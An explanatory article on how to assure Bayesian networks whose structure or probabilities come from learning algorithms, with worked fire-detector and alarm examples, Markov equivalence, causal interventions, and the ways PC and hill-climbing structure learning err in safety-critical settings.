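# Assuring Bayesian Networks Built by Learning Algorithms

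## Bayesian networks, learning from data, and what assurance asks for

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables, with a probability distribution for each node given its parents (the nodes whose arrows point into it). Judea Pearl devised the idea in 1985 as a model of how people combine evidence from several sources. People now use these networks to diagnose disease, find faults in machinery and navigate autonomous vehicles, mostly to support someone else's decision. In *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Douthwaite (2018) found no published account of a Bayesian network in a directly safety-critical role.

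An arrow from A to B records that B depends directly on A. The missing arrows matter just as much. In an example from Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*, an arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer and another from cancer to a cloudy X-ray, but none from smoking to the X-ray. Once a doctor knows that the patient has cancer, knowing about the smoking adds nothing to the forecast of the X-ray. The general rule, the Markov condition, is that each variable is independent of everything except its own descendants, given its parents. It allows the joint probability of all the variables to split into a product of small pieces:

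$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \text{parents of }X_i)$$

When each variable has a finite number of states, each piece is a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each state of a variable for every combination of its parents' states. A well-known teaching network for lung disease has eight yes/no variables, so a full list of their joint probabilities has 256 entries, but the tables together need at most 36.

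### A fire detector worked by hand

Hawkins and McDermid (2005), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks in Critical Applications*, describe a simplified fire detector: one node for the fire, with arrows to four nodes for sensors, none of them fully reliable. Two sensors and some invented numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the probability of a fire, before anyone looks at a sensor, be 0.10, and let the two sensor tables be these:

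| Probability that the sensor reports | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Flame sensor | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Smoke sensor | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Inference means computing the probability of some variables given observed values of others. Suppose that the flame sensor reports and the smoke sensor stays silent. The product formula gives 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.018 for those readings together with a fire, and 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0405 for the same readings without one. The probability of a fire is then 0.018 divided by the sum of the two, or about 31%. The other combinations work the same way:

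| Flame sensor | Smoke sensor | With fire | Without fire | Probability of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reports | reports | 0.0720 | 0.0045 | 94% |
| reports | silent | 0.0180 | 0.0405 | 31% |
| silent | reports | 0.0080 | 0.0855 | 8.6% |
| silent | silent | 0.0020 | 0.7695 | 0.26% |

A large network has too many combinations of values to list. Exact inference software rearranges the graph to reach the same answer without building the full joint table. When the network is too densely connected for that, developers use approximate methods, many of which draw random samples and so add their own sampling error to the answer.

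Hawkins and McDermid start from the same 10% probability of fire, using their own illustrative tables and all four sensors. The probability drops to 0.034% when every sensor is silent and rises to 11.8% when only the flame sensor reports fire. They think 0.034% is probably low enough to act as if there is no fire, but nobody can safely assume so at 11.8%. The designer can't sound the alarm at every slight sign of fire either, because false alarms are also hazardous, especially where the alarm sets off extinguishers automatically. The invented system will therefore sound the alarm at 20% and discharge the extinguishers at 90%.

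### Learning the graph and learning the numbers

Kitson and colleagues divide the construction of a Bayesian network into two phases, first the graph and then the probabilities. In either phase, developers can draw on experts, data or both. Structure learning uses an algorithm to choose the graph from data, and parameter learning uses one to estimate the probabilities for a given graph. A learned network is one whose graph, probabilities or both came from a learning algorithm, and which its developers fixed before deployment.

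In its simplest form, parameter learning is counting. If the flame sensor reported in 45 of 50 recorded fires, the estimate for that entry of the table is 0.90. Experts find it hard to quantify such dependences, and a large network needs more figures than anyone could collect by interview. Unsurprisingly, then, Douthwaite describes parameter learning as more widely used than structure learning. Recovering the right graph is also generally harder than estimating the parameters, and data alone may not determine the direction of an arrow, since different graphs can encode exactly the same conditional independences (Markov equivalence).

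The two tasks are not independent. With *G* for the graph, Θ for the probabilities and *D* for the data, *A Bayesian Hierarchical Score for Structure Learning from Related Data Sets* (2020) gives the whole of learning as one product:

$$P(G,\Theta\mid D)=P(G\mid D)\cdot P(\Theta\mid G,D)$$

The first factor is structure learning and the second is parameter learning. Parameter learning takes the graph as given, so it does not correct mistakes in the graph. Suppose that welding sometimes sets off both sensors at once, so that without a fire they report together 4% of the time. The graph above has no arrow between the sensors, so the network calculates this figure as 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Even if every entry in the tables is right, including each sensor's false alarm rate, the network will give a 94% probability of fire when both sensors report. The correct figure is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.036),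 about 67%. The extinguishers therefore go off in a case where the correct probability would have triggered only the alarm.

Douthwaite distinguishes off-line learning, which ends before deployment, from on-line learning, which continues in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction but uses the terms "learned" and "learning" AI, partly because "on-line" might suggest an internet connection. One problem with learning in service is that an attacker could steer the system by feeding its sensors slightly biased inputs, without touching the software. A learned network, as the term is used here, does not change in service. The FAA's position, as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, is that developers can do the safety assurance for such systems as part of design and validation.

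If the network stays fixed after release, a table that was correct at first becomes inaccurate as a sensor wears out. Hawkins and McDermid suggest adding a node for each sensor's condition (working, degraded, failed). If the designers supply table entries for each condition in advance, ordinary inference can, without further learning, discount a sensor whose readings keep disagreeing with the others.

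### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Verification is checking that a product meets its specification. Validation is checking that both the product and its specification serve the intended use. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. The fire detector has at least two hazards, an undetected fire and an unnecessary discharge. A part's criticality is how much it can contribute to a hazard, and more critical parts need more evidence. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Some regimes require such an argument, as the UK Ministry of Defence does for the safety of its systems. Others, including civil aviation, have relied more on set objectives that a developer must meet. Both approaches share the aim the FAA gives for safety assurance, which is to provide sufficient justification that the risks are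 acceptable.

Writers on Bayesian networks do not always use "verification" and "validation" in this way. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) treats verification as checking that developers built the network to its conceptual specification, which it explains as how well the network fits the data, and validation as estimating how accurately the network predicts. However, a network can fit a data set very well and still fail to meet its specification, because the data set only records what happened in certain places at certain times.

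Verification of ordinary software relies on traceability. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft, developers break high-level requirements down into low-level ones and then into code, and they test the result against each level. For the most critical software, they must also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. This process presupposes that people wrote those lines for reasons they can explain. According to the FAA, conventional aviation assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

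### The learning algorithm in the programmer's place

Douthwaite's central argument is that this presupposition fails for a learned network. The inference software is general, so the same program can run a network for fires or one for gearbox faults with no change to its code. What the system does therefore depends mainly on the network, which is the product of a data set, a learning algorithm and the settings the developer chose before learning started (often called hyperparameters), such as the weight of a prior. The algorithm has thus "(partially)" taken the place of the programmer, and the developer's job has shifted towards choosing and configuring it. The algorithm's properties shape the finished system's behaviour even if the algorithm is never installed in that system. In *Safety-Critical Software and Safety-Critical Artificial Intelligence*, Douthwaite and Kelly (2018) also link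 a network's structure and parameters to the behaviour of the software that uses it.

The fire detector, for example, must raise the alarm for a smouldering fire once the smoke sensor has picked it up. Conventional software would have a line of code that compares the smoke level with a limit and sounds the alarm, but the network's software has no such line. Its code multiplies, adds, divides and compares the result with 20%, and whether a smouldering fire triggers the alarm depends on numbers in the tables.

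Suppose the 50 recorded fires used to estimate the flame sensor's entry of 0.90 were all test fires in trays of liquid fuel, which burn with a bright flame. In the building where the system will be installed, most fires smoulder at first, and the flame sensor detects only 30% of all fires, while the smoke sensor detects every kind as well as before. With smoke reported and no flame, the network gives an 8.6% probability of fire, and the alarm stays silent. With the correct entry of 0.30, the calculation would give 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.056 with a fire and 0.0855 without. The probability of fire would then be about 40%, and the alarm would sound.

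Examining the program will not reveal this. Tests can exercise every branch of the inference code, and a check against hand calculation will succeed, because 8.6% is the right answer for the table as it stands. Holding back some of the 50 fires for testing won't help either, since those are tray fires too. Douthwaite cites the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander, lost on Mars in 2016, as a real case of sound software with a bad model. On this account, the software ran as intended, and the fault lay in an oversimplified model of the atmospheric dynamics of the descent. The case is only an analogy, because that model was not a learned network.

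DO-178C has provisions for data that developers load alongside the program, and these could presumably cover the finished tables of numbers. But as Douthwaite points out, those provisions concern data physically present in the system, and the records of the 50 fires are not. Learning algorithms also differ from compilers, which have written machine code in the programmer's place for decades and are not installed on the aircraft either. A compiler starts from source text in which somebody has already expressed the requirement, so a reviewer can compare its output with that text, whereas a learning algorithm starts from observations in which nobody has expressed a requirement.

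Learning seems to be responsible for only part of the difficulty. A Bayesian network has no line of code for the smouldering fire even when an expert types 0.90 into the table by hand. Learning changes where the number comes from. The expert can say why it is 0.90 and for what sort of fire, but explaining a learned 0.90 requires examining the records, counting rule and settings that produced it.

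However, learning determines only part of the network. People still decide which variables to include, what states they can take and which data to collect, and often they draw the graph. The result is also much easier to read than the weights of a neural network. The entry of 0.90 is the probability that this sensor reports when there is a fire, and a tester who doubts it can light some fires of the right kind. A requirement can also be stated as a property of the network, if not of the code, such as that the probability of fire given smoke and no flame must be at least 20%. *BayesL* (2025) offers a formal language for stating and checking such properties, and gives as one reason that practitioners need to ask whether a network has the properties they expect, especially when it was inferred from data.

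The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* found that existing software assurance practices do not cover assurance requirements for data-driven learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps the traditional process for the system as a whole and adds an adapted one, "learning assurance", for the parts that come from data. Its first regulatory proposal on AI, which covers data-driven systems, opened for a three-month consultation in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). These measures are not specific to Bayesian networks, but Douthwaite drew up a separate list of verification and validation objectives for such networks, which covers the data, the network and the algorithms that produced it as well as the code.

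## What a learned network has to get right: decisions, probabilities or causes

Verifying a learned network requires first deciding what would make it correct. A developer might claim that the network leads to acceptable decisions, that its probabilities match the joint distribution of the variables in the environment where the system will operate, or that its arrows run from cause to effect. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

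The decision claim is usually the easiest to meet, because a wide range of probabilities leads to the same action. Hawkins and McDermid propose giving each outcome a value and choosing the action with the best expected total. Their illustrative scores are +10 for a suppressed fire, −100 for an unsuppressed fire, −30 for an unnecessary discharge and −1 for waiting for more readings. If *p* is the probability of fire and we assume that correctly standing down scores zero, then over a single step discharging the extinguishers is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), standing down is worth −100*p*, and waiting is worth −1. The system should therefore stand down when *p* is below 1%, discharge when it is above 72.5% and wait in between. If the network gives 50% when the correct figure is 5%, the system still waits, as it should.

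Correct probabilities don't guarantee acceptable decisions either, since the designer can still set a threshold in the wrong place. The thresholds therefore need separate evidence.

The probability claim matters when people or programs use the network's probabilities directly. A doctor may weigh a 31% chance of disease against the risks of an operation, or a program may combine it with costs that change from day to day. The developer then can't know in advance which errors are harmless. Most users need only a few conditional probabilities, but they can query a Bayesian network about any of its variables, so the developer can easily end up claiming that the whole joint distribution is accurate.

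The causal claim matters when somebody uses the network to predict the effect of changing one of its variables, for instance by giving a drug or replacing a part. A network that only recognises fires does not need it. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that we cannot tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

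### The argument that structure is unimportant

Hawkins and McDermid take a position that would make assurance a good deal simpler. In their view the structure of a machine-learned network is unimportant, because the learning process will build a network that correctly represents the data. The argument needs five steps, and they leave the last two unstated:

1. An arrow in a Bayesian network need not represent a cause.
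2. A different set of arrows, with different tables, can give the same probabilities.
3. The learning algorithm will produce a network that correctly represents the data.
4. The data represent the conditions in which the system will operate.
5. Nobody needs anything from the network except its probabilities.

They think structure matters much more in a network built by experts than in a learned one. People have to understand the causal relationships to verify an expert-built network, and its structure may encode independences that the developers need to preserve. Douthwaite considers structure important in learned networks too, because it defines how the network reasons and affects how well people can interpret it, while parameter learning mostly adjusts how strongly the variables depend on one another.

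### Graphs that give the same probabilities

It is true that an arrow need not represent a cause, and that a developer can often redraw the arrows and keep the probabilities. The exact condition is Markov equivalence, which Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, illustrate with four graphs of three variables:

| Graph | *a* and *c* when nobody knows *b* | *a* and *c* once somebody knows *b* |
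|---|---|---|
| Chain: *a* → *b* → *c* | dependent | independent |
| Reversed chain: *a* ← *b* ← *c* | dependent | independent |
| Fork: *a* ← *b* → *c* | dependent | independent |
| Collider: *a* → *b* ← *c* | independent | dependent |

The chains and the fork are equivalent because Bayes' rule converts the tables of one into the tables of another, since P(*a*)P(*b*|*a*) and P(*b*)P(*a*|*b*) are equal. The collider is not equivalent to them. *Graphical Models in a Nutshell*, by Koller, Friedman and colleagues, gives an example in which pneumonia and tuberculosis can both cause shadows on the lung. The two diseases are unrelated in the general population, but once a doctor sees the shadows, evidence of pneumonia makes tuberculosis less likely.

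Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs of any size are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not linked. One drawing can therefore represent a whole class of equivalent graphs. It keeps an arrowhead only where every graph in the class has it and leaves the other links undirected.

The two-sensor fire detector is a fork, with arrows from the fire to each sensor. A chain from the flame sensor to the fire to the smoke sensor makes no physical sense but would give exactly the same probabilities. Reversing both arrows in the fork produces a collider, which makes the sensors independent. With the tables used earlier, the flame sensor reports 13.5% of the time and the smoke sensor 17%, so under the collider both would report together 2.3% of the time, instead of the correct 7.65%.

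The reversed graph can give the right figure if the developer adds an arrow between the sensors. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can represent any distribution. A graph is an I-map (independence map) of a distribution if every independence it encodes holds in the distribution. A fully linked graph encodes no independences, so it is an I-map of any distribution over its variables. An I-map is minimal if removing any arrow would stop it being an I-map, and a perfect map encodes exactly the independences that hold.

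So a different structure is always available, but it may need many more numbers. With four sensors, the graph with arrows from the fire to each sensor needs 9 numbers. A graph that lists the sensors first and the fire last generally needs all ten possible arrows and 31 numbers. With ten sensors, the two graphs need 21 and 2,047 numbers. The sensors-first graph can be a minimal I-map and still fail to show that the sensors are independent of one another once we know whether there is a fire.

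### From the data to the world

A learned network can represent its training data perfectly and still be inaccurate on new cases, because the data are only a sample. Douthwaite imagines one diagnostic network that is 99% accurate on its training cases and 75% accurate on test cases, and another that is about 90% accurate on both. Developers will typically choose the second, although it represents the training data less well.

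The choice of graph affects how many records are needed to estimate its tables. In the ten-sensor graph with the fire last, the table for the fire has 1,024 rows, one for each combination of readings. A thousand records would leave at least 24 of those rows empty, and in practice far more. When the arrows run from the fire to the sensors, each sensor's table has only two rows, and every record helps to fill one of them. Having too few arrows also does harm, as the missing arrow between the two sensors that welding sets off together shows. Discovering such a dependence takes data, and Verma and Pearl note that the number of samples needed to test whether two variables are independent, given a set of others, grows exponentially with the size of that set.

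More data would ease these problems, but inferring a graph from independences also requires assuming faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition. Under faithfulness, every independence in the distribution follows from the graph. This can fail because of what Koller and colleagues call "flukes in the particular choice of parameters". Lecture slides by Koller include a distribution that works like a staircase light with two switches, which is on when the switches are in different positions. If people leave each switch up or down at random, the position of one switch alone doesn't help predict whether the light is on, though the two positions together determine it. No graph represents exactly the independences in this distribution.

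Verma and Pearl cite a result that such coincidences have probability zero under reasonable assumptions, which makes it natural to assume they don't occur. This seems less reassuring for engineered systems than for natural ones, because engineers choose parameters on purpose. A good thermostat makes a room's temperature almost independent of the outside temperature, even though the outside temperature affects the room.

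Hidden common causes can also make a network's causal claims wrong. If nobody recorded welding as a variable, an algorithm could account for the joint false alarms with an arrow from the flame sensor to the smoke sensor. With no fire, the smoke sensor would then report 80% of the time if the flame sensor reported and 6.3% of the time if it did not. These figures match the data, and the network gives the correct 67% when both sensors report, so the decision and probability claims still hold. But the arrow, read causally, implies that covering the flame sensor would cut the smoke sensor's false alarm rate from 10% to 6.3%, when the rate would actually stay at 10%.

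The order of events sometimes reveals a hidden cause that the network's fit to its data would not. If every graph that fits the data has an arrow from *a* to *b*, but *b* happens before *a*, Verma and Pearl suggest positing an unrecorded cause of both.

### Reading the graph and running it

A reviewer also needs to understand the network, but the argument assumes that only its probabilities matter. Koller and Friedman (2009), in *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, say that one advantage of these models is that a human expert can understand and evaluate them, and warn that opaque models can easily produce unexplained and even undesirable answers. This seems to matter at least as much when an algorithm drew the graph, because there is no designer to ask about an odd arrow. But a readable graph can also mislead. Douthwaite warns that a structure-learning algorithm may produce dependences that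 people interpret as causal where no causal relationship exists.

Hawkins and McDermid give structure more weight in their practical advice. They would start from the hazards, relate each one to a critical node, assess the causal links between that node and the others, and only then decide where machine learning is appropriate. A stable structure should be emerging before any of the probability tables exist. They also require both the structure and the probabilities to be validated before certification. This advice is hard to reconcile with their claim that a learned structure is unimportant. However, they allow networks that are partly learned and partly built by experts, and would choose between the two methods partly by how important the structural properties are, so perhaps they meant the claim only for the parts of a network where only the probabilities matter.

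According to Koller and Friedman, models fitted to data usually reflect their subject much better than models built purely by hand, which is a reason to learn the details from data.

Structure also affects how long the system takes to answer. A common method of exact inference begins by linking the unlinked parents of each variable and dropping the arrowheads. Equivalent graphs are identical after this step and so take the same time to run, but a graph with many more links can take far longer. Douthwaite warns that structure learning can make a network too complex for the chosen inference method. The developer must then accept an approximate answer or a slow one, which in a fire detector is hazardous even if the answer is correct.

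### Observing an alarm and disconnecting it

Suppose a machine is faulty 10% of the time. Its alarm sounds 90% of the time when there is a fault and 5% of the time when there is not. One network has an arrow from fault to alarm and stores these numbers. Another has an arrow from alarm to fault and stores the results of Bayes' rule: the alarm sounds 13.5% of the time, and the probability of a fault is 66.7% when it sounds and 1.2% when it is silent. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, and with these tables both networks give the same result for every query about observations.

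Disconnecting the alarm is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(alarm = silent) to distinguish it from observing that the alarm is silent. We calculate its effect by removing every arrow into the alarm, fixing the alarm's value, and leaving all the other tables unchanged.

| Probability of a fault | Fault → alarm | Alarm → fault |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the alarm | 10% | 10% |
| Alarm observed sounding | 66.7% | 66.7% |
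| Alarm observed silent | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Alarm disconnected | 10% | 1.2% |

If the arrow runs from fault to alarm, disconnecting the alarm removes that arrow and P(fault) correctly stays at 0.1. If the arrow is reversed, there is no arrow into the alarm to remove, so the table row for a silent alarm still applies and P(fault) drops to about 0.012, as if disconnecting the alarm prevented nearly nine in ten faults.

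A network with the arrow the right way round, fault → alarm, also gives 1.2% if the software enters the disconnected alarm as an ordinary observation of silence. One remedy is to add a node for whether the alarm is connected, with an arrow into the alarm, which makes the alarm a collider. If the records include periods when someone had disconnected the alarm for reasons unrelated to faults, then assuming faithfulness, the data can rule out an arrow from alarm to fault, but they can't by themselves rule out a hidden common cause of the two.

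The direction of the arrow also matters when conditions change between releases. Suppose the fault rate doubles to 20% while the alarm works as before. In the fault → alarm network, the developer changes only the fault rate. In the reversed network, all three numbers must change. The alarm now sounds 22% of the time, and the probability of a fault is 81.8% when it sounds and 2.6% when it is silent. A developer who updated only the alarm rate would get a fault rate of 15.6% instead of 20%. Pearl describes causal assumptions as identifying the relationships that stay the same when external conditions change, which in this example is the alarm's response to a fault.

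More records of the same kind would not settle which way the arrow runs. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) distinguish three levels of question: what we see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. They proved that information at one level almost always leaves questions at the higher levels undetermined. Using colliders to orient arrows is consistent with this result because the method adds an assumption, faithfulness, to the data. Pearl classes faithfulness as a causal assumption for this reason.

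Hawkins and McDermid are therefore right about equivalent graphs, provided that the tables are correct and people use the network only to interpret observations. When graphs are not equivalent, Douthwaite's argument is stronger, because a missing link imposes an independence that no choice of table entries can undo, and a surplus link uses up data. However, the direction of many arrows doesn't affect inferences from observations, although it does matter for choosing actions.

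### Turning each claim into a requirement

A requirement for the decision claim specifies what action must follow in a given situation, such as "the alarm must sound when the smoke sensor reports, whatever the flame sensor does". Software can check whether the finished network meets the requirement. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) describes a method for checking networks against design specifications before deployment, and a case study in which the method identified potential errors in a real-world network. A network that passes meets the rule, but the developer still needs trials in realistic conditions to find out whether the rule produces acceptable rates of missed fires and false alarms.

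For the probability claim, nobody can check every entry of a large joint distribution, because even thirty yes/no variables have more than a billion combinations. The developer can instead list the probabilities that users will rely on and the independences behind them, set a tolerance for each, and test them on new records. If the fire network has no arrow between its sensors, it predicts about 10 joint false alarms in 2,000 fire-free readings. The building with the welding would produce about 80, so the network would fail the test. *BayesL* can express requirements on marginal and conditional probabilities, but checking them against the network alone would not reveal this error, because the network is consistent with its own tables.

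The causal claim needs a requirement about an intervention, for example "disconnecting the alarm must leave the predicted fault rate unchanged". Pearl holds that causal assumptions cannot be verified even in principle without experimental control. In this case, a developer could disconnect the alarms on 1,000 machines chosen at random and inspect the machines for faults. The fault → alarm network predicts about 100 faulty machines and the reversed network about 12. Where such a trial would be too dangerous, the developer has to justify the arrow's direction with other evidence, such as a wiring diagram, the order of events or expert review, and the assurance case should record it as an assumption. A developer who does not want to make the causal claim can instead write a restriction that no person or program may use the network to predict the effect of changing one of its variables.

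## How structure-learning algorithms choose a graph and how they err

The number of possible graphs grows too fast for a structure-learning algorithm to try them all. Four variables allow 543 directed graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. For discrete variables, there are two main families of algorithm. Constraint-based algorithms test which variables are independent and build a graph to match the results. Score-based algorithms score each graph they visit on how well it fits the data and move towards graphs with higher scores. The two families make different kinds of error, so a reviewer needs to know which one produced a graph.

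### Learning from independence tests

The best-known constraint-based algorithm is PC, named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Colombo and Maathuis (2012) describe it in three steps in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*. To illustrate the steps, suppose that fire and welding can each set off a flame sensor, and that the sensor sets off an alarm. The true graph is then fire → sensor ← welding, with sensor → alarm.

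1. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables, which makes six links here. It tests each pair on its own and removes the link between fire and welding, which are independent. It then tests the pairs that are still linked, given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. Fire and the alarm are independent given the sensor, and so are welding and the alarm, so PC removes those two links as well. Each time, it notes which variables made the pair independent (the separating set).
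2. PC looks at each trio in which two unlinked variables share a neighbour. If the neighbour is not in the pair's separating set, the trio must be a collider. Fire and welding were independent without the sensor's help, so PC draws an arrow from each of them into the sensor.
3. PC directs as many of the remaining links as it can, by ruling out directions that would create a cycle or a new collider. An arrow from the alarm to the sensor would create a new collider, so the arrow must run from the sensor to the alarm.

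PC returns the correct Markov equivalence class if its tests make no mistakes, no common cause is missing from the records, and faithfulness holds. On real records, the tests do make mistakes. The developer chooses a significance threshold, often 5%, and PC removes a link whenever a test fails to find a dependence at that level. In effect, it treats a lack of evidence for dependence as evidence of independence. The threshold limits how often a single test keeps a link between independent variables, but not how often a test misses a real dependence. Lowering the threshold usually produces a graph with fewer links, and more of the real ones are missed.

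A wrong test result can cause errors elsewhere in the graph, not just in the link being tested. Suppose the records contain so few fires that fire and the alarm appear independent in the first round of tests. PC removes the link between them, as it should have done later anyway, but it records an empty separating set instead of one containing the sensor. In the second step, PC therefore treats the sensor as a collider between fire and the alarm, and draws an arrow from the alarm to the sensor. In the resulting graph, a fire does not make the alarm more likely to sound.

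That mistake can be detected because the tests found welding and the alarm dependent, while the final graph implies they are independent. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes scores that count such contradictions, but it also gives examples of errors that produce none. In one, *X* affects *Y* and *Y* affects *Z*, each with a coefficient of 0.2 and noise of variance 1, so the effect of *X* on *Z* is only 0.04. With 1,000 records, a test at the 5% level would miss this effect about three times in four. When it does, PC returns the collider *X* → *Y* ← *Z*, which agrees with every test it ran.

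More records would correct that error, but they don't help when faithfulness fails. In another example from Faltenbacher and colleagues, *X* affects *Y* directly with a coefficient of +2, and also through two intermediate variables with a combined effect of −2. These effects cancel, so PC finds *X* and *Y* independent and removes the direct link. If an engineer later held one of the intermediate variables fixed, *X* would start to affect *Y* strongly, but the learned network would predict no effect.

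The original PC algorithm's output also depends on the order of the columns in the data, which ought to be irrelevant. The algorithm updates each variable's neighbours after every removal, and the neighbours determine which tests it runs next, so the effect of an early mistake depends on the column order. Colombo and Maathuis shuffled the columns of a yeast data set 25 times. The data covered 5,361 genes but only 63 organisms. Each run produced about 5,000 links, of which about 1,500 appeared in every run and about 2,000 in no more than half of them. This was an extreme case, and they found the problem to be minor when there are few variables. Their modified version, PC-Stable, waits until the end of each round to update the neighbours, which makes the choice of links independent of column order. According to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016), PC-Stable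 runs more tests and takes longer.

### Learning by scoring graphs

Hill-climbing, the simplest score-based algorithm, usually starts with no arrows. At each step it scores every graph that it can reach by adding, deleting or reversing one arrow, and moves to the best of them. It stops when no single change improves the score. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, give in a form equivalent to this one:

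$$\mathrm{BIC}(G,D)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}N_{ijk}\ln\frac{N_{ijk}}{N_{ij}}\;-\;K\cdot\frac{\ln N}{2}\cdot F$$

Here *i* runs over the variables, *j* over the rows of each variable's table (one for each combination of its parents' states) and *k* over the variable's own states. *N*ᵢⱼₖ is the number of records with that combination and that state, *N*ᵢⱼ is the number for the row, and *N* is the total. *F* is the number of probabilities the tables need, and *K* is a setting that developers normally leave at 1.

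The first part is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the data are when the tables match the counts. Adding an arrow never lowers it, so on its own it would favour linking every variable to every other. The second part is a penalty of (ln *N*)/2 for each extra number in the tables. With the earlier figures for the fire detector, an arrow from the fire to the flame sensor improves the fit by about 0.185 nats per record (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). Over 100 records, the arrow raises the log-likelihood by about 18.5 and the penalty by 2.3, so hill-climbing adds it.

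With enough records, the correct equivalence class gets the best BIC score, under much the same assumptions as PC: complete and independent records, faithfulness, and no unrecorded common causes such as the welding that sets off both sensors. Even when these assumptions hold, hill-climbing may miss the graph with the best score, because it can stop at a graph that no single change improves although a much better one exists. This may have happened in *BayesInsights* (2026), which describes networks that model software delivery at Bloomberg. Graphs that experts had refined scored better on BIC than those from hill-climbing, so if the search used the same score and data, it missed a better graph.

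A common remedy is tabu search, which allows a limited number of steps that lower the score. *Ordering-Based Search* (2012) describes hill-climbing with a tabu list and random restarts as surprisingly hard to beat.

Column order affects hill-climbing more than PC. BIC gives equivalent graphs the same score, so the first arrow scores the same in either direction, and common software breaks the tie by column order. Later steps build on that arbitrary choice. On Hailfinder, a standard weather network, the directions of the first eight arrows were all chosen this way.

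To measure the effect, Kitson and Constantinou generated records from 16 published networks with between 8 and 109 variables, and put the columns in the best possible order, the worst possible order and alphabetical order. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of learned links that are correct with the share of true links that the algorithm found, and runs from 0 to 1. They compared equivalence classes, so no algorithm lost marks for directions that the data could not determine. With hill-climbing and between 1,000 and 1,000,000 records, these changes had the following average effects:

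| Change | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Worst column order to best | +0.41 |
| Alphabetical order to best | +0.22 |
| A hundred times as many records | +0.16 |
| BIC replaced by BDeu, another common score | 0.03 |

A developer cannot deliberately choose the best column order, because that requires knowing the true graph. Yet the arbitrary order of columns in a spreadsheet can matter more than a hundredfold increase in data. Moving from the worst order to the best had a smaller effect on tabu search (0.28) and a much smaller one on PC-Stable (0.04). The learned networks' fit to the data varied far less than their graphs did, so a developer who checked only the fit would probably not notice the effect of column order. *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (2025) presents versions of hill-climbing and tabu search that ignore column order and derive an order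 from the data. Their output is usefully repeatable, but the graph can still be wrong.

### A dependence that is rare but dangerous

Even a perfect search has a more serious limitation for safety, which comes from the score. Suppose that 1 machine in 1,000 has a manufacturing defect that raises its chance of failure from 1% to 50%. Over all machines, the failure rate is 1.049%. The average gain in fit from an arrow between the defect and the failure is the gain for defective machines plus the gain for sound ones, each weighted by how common they are:

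$$0.001\left(0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01049}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.98951}\right)+0.999\left(0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01049}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.98951}\right)\approx 0.0016$$

The gain for a defective machine is large, about 1.59 nats, but multiplying by 0.001 makes it tiny. The arrow adds one number to the tables, so BIC charges (ln *N*)/2 for it. If the records match the true proportions, the gain overtakes the penalty only at about 2,430 records:

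| Records | Expected number of defective machines | Gain in fit at the true proportions | BIC penalty | Chance that BIC favours the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.5 | about 30% |
| 2,430 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | about 45% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16.0 | 4.6 | about 94% |

The last column accounts for sampling variation. About 37% of data sets with 1,000 records would contain no defective machine. If a data set contains exactly one and it failed, the gain is about 4.6, so BIC favours the arrow and the table will give defective machines a 100% chance of failure. If that machine did not fail, BIC rejects the arrow, and the network will assign a machine with a known defect a 1% risk of failure instead of 50%.

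The break-even point is higher if the failure already has other parents. With three yes/no parents, the failure's table has eight rows, so a fourth parent adds eight numbers instead of one. If the gain per record stays the same, the break-even point rises to about 25,000 records.

Independence tests have a similar weakness. If the records matched the true proportions, a standard likelihood-ratio test would require at least about 1,200 records to detect the dependence at the 5% level, and about 2,100 at the 1% level.

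BIC is designed to measure fit averaged over all records, and its formula does not account for harm. The defect's arrow would score about the same as one showing that a harmless outcome has a 52.8% chance of happening on half of all days and a 47.2% chance on the rest. A high score is therefore not evidence that the graph contains the dependences that matter for a hazard.

Theoretical guarantees for these algorithms often have the same limitation. Friedman (2013), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Bayesian Networks*, calculated how many records such a learner needs to get within a chosen entropy distance of the true distribution, and entropy distance is also an average. In our example, a network without the defect's arrow is only 0.0016 nats from the truth, so a guarantee of accuracy to within 0.01 nats would allow the omission. *On the Number of Samples Needed to Learn the Correct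 Structure* (2012) points out that learning the correct structure is generally much harder than approximating the distribution.

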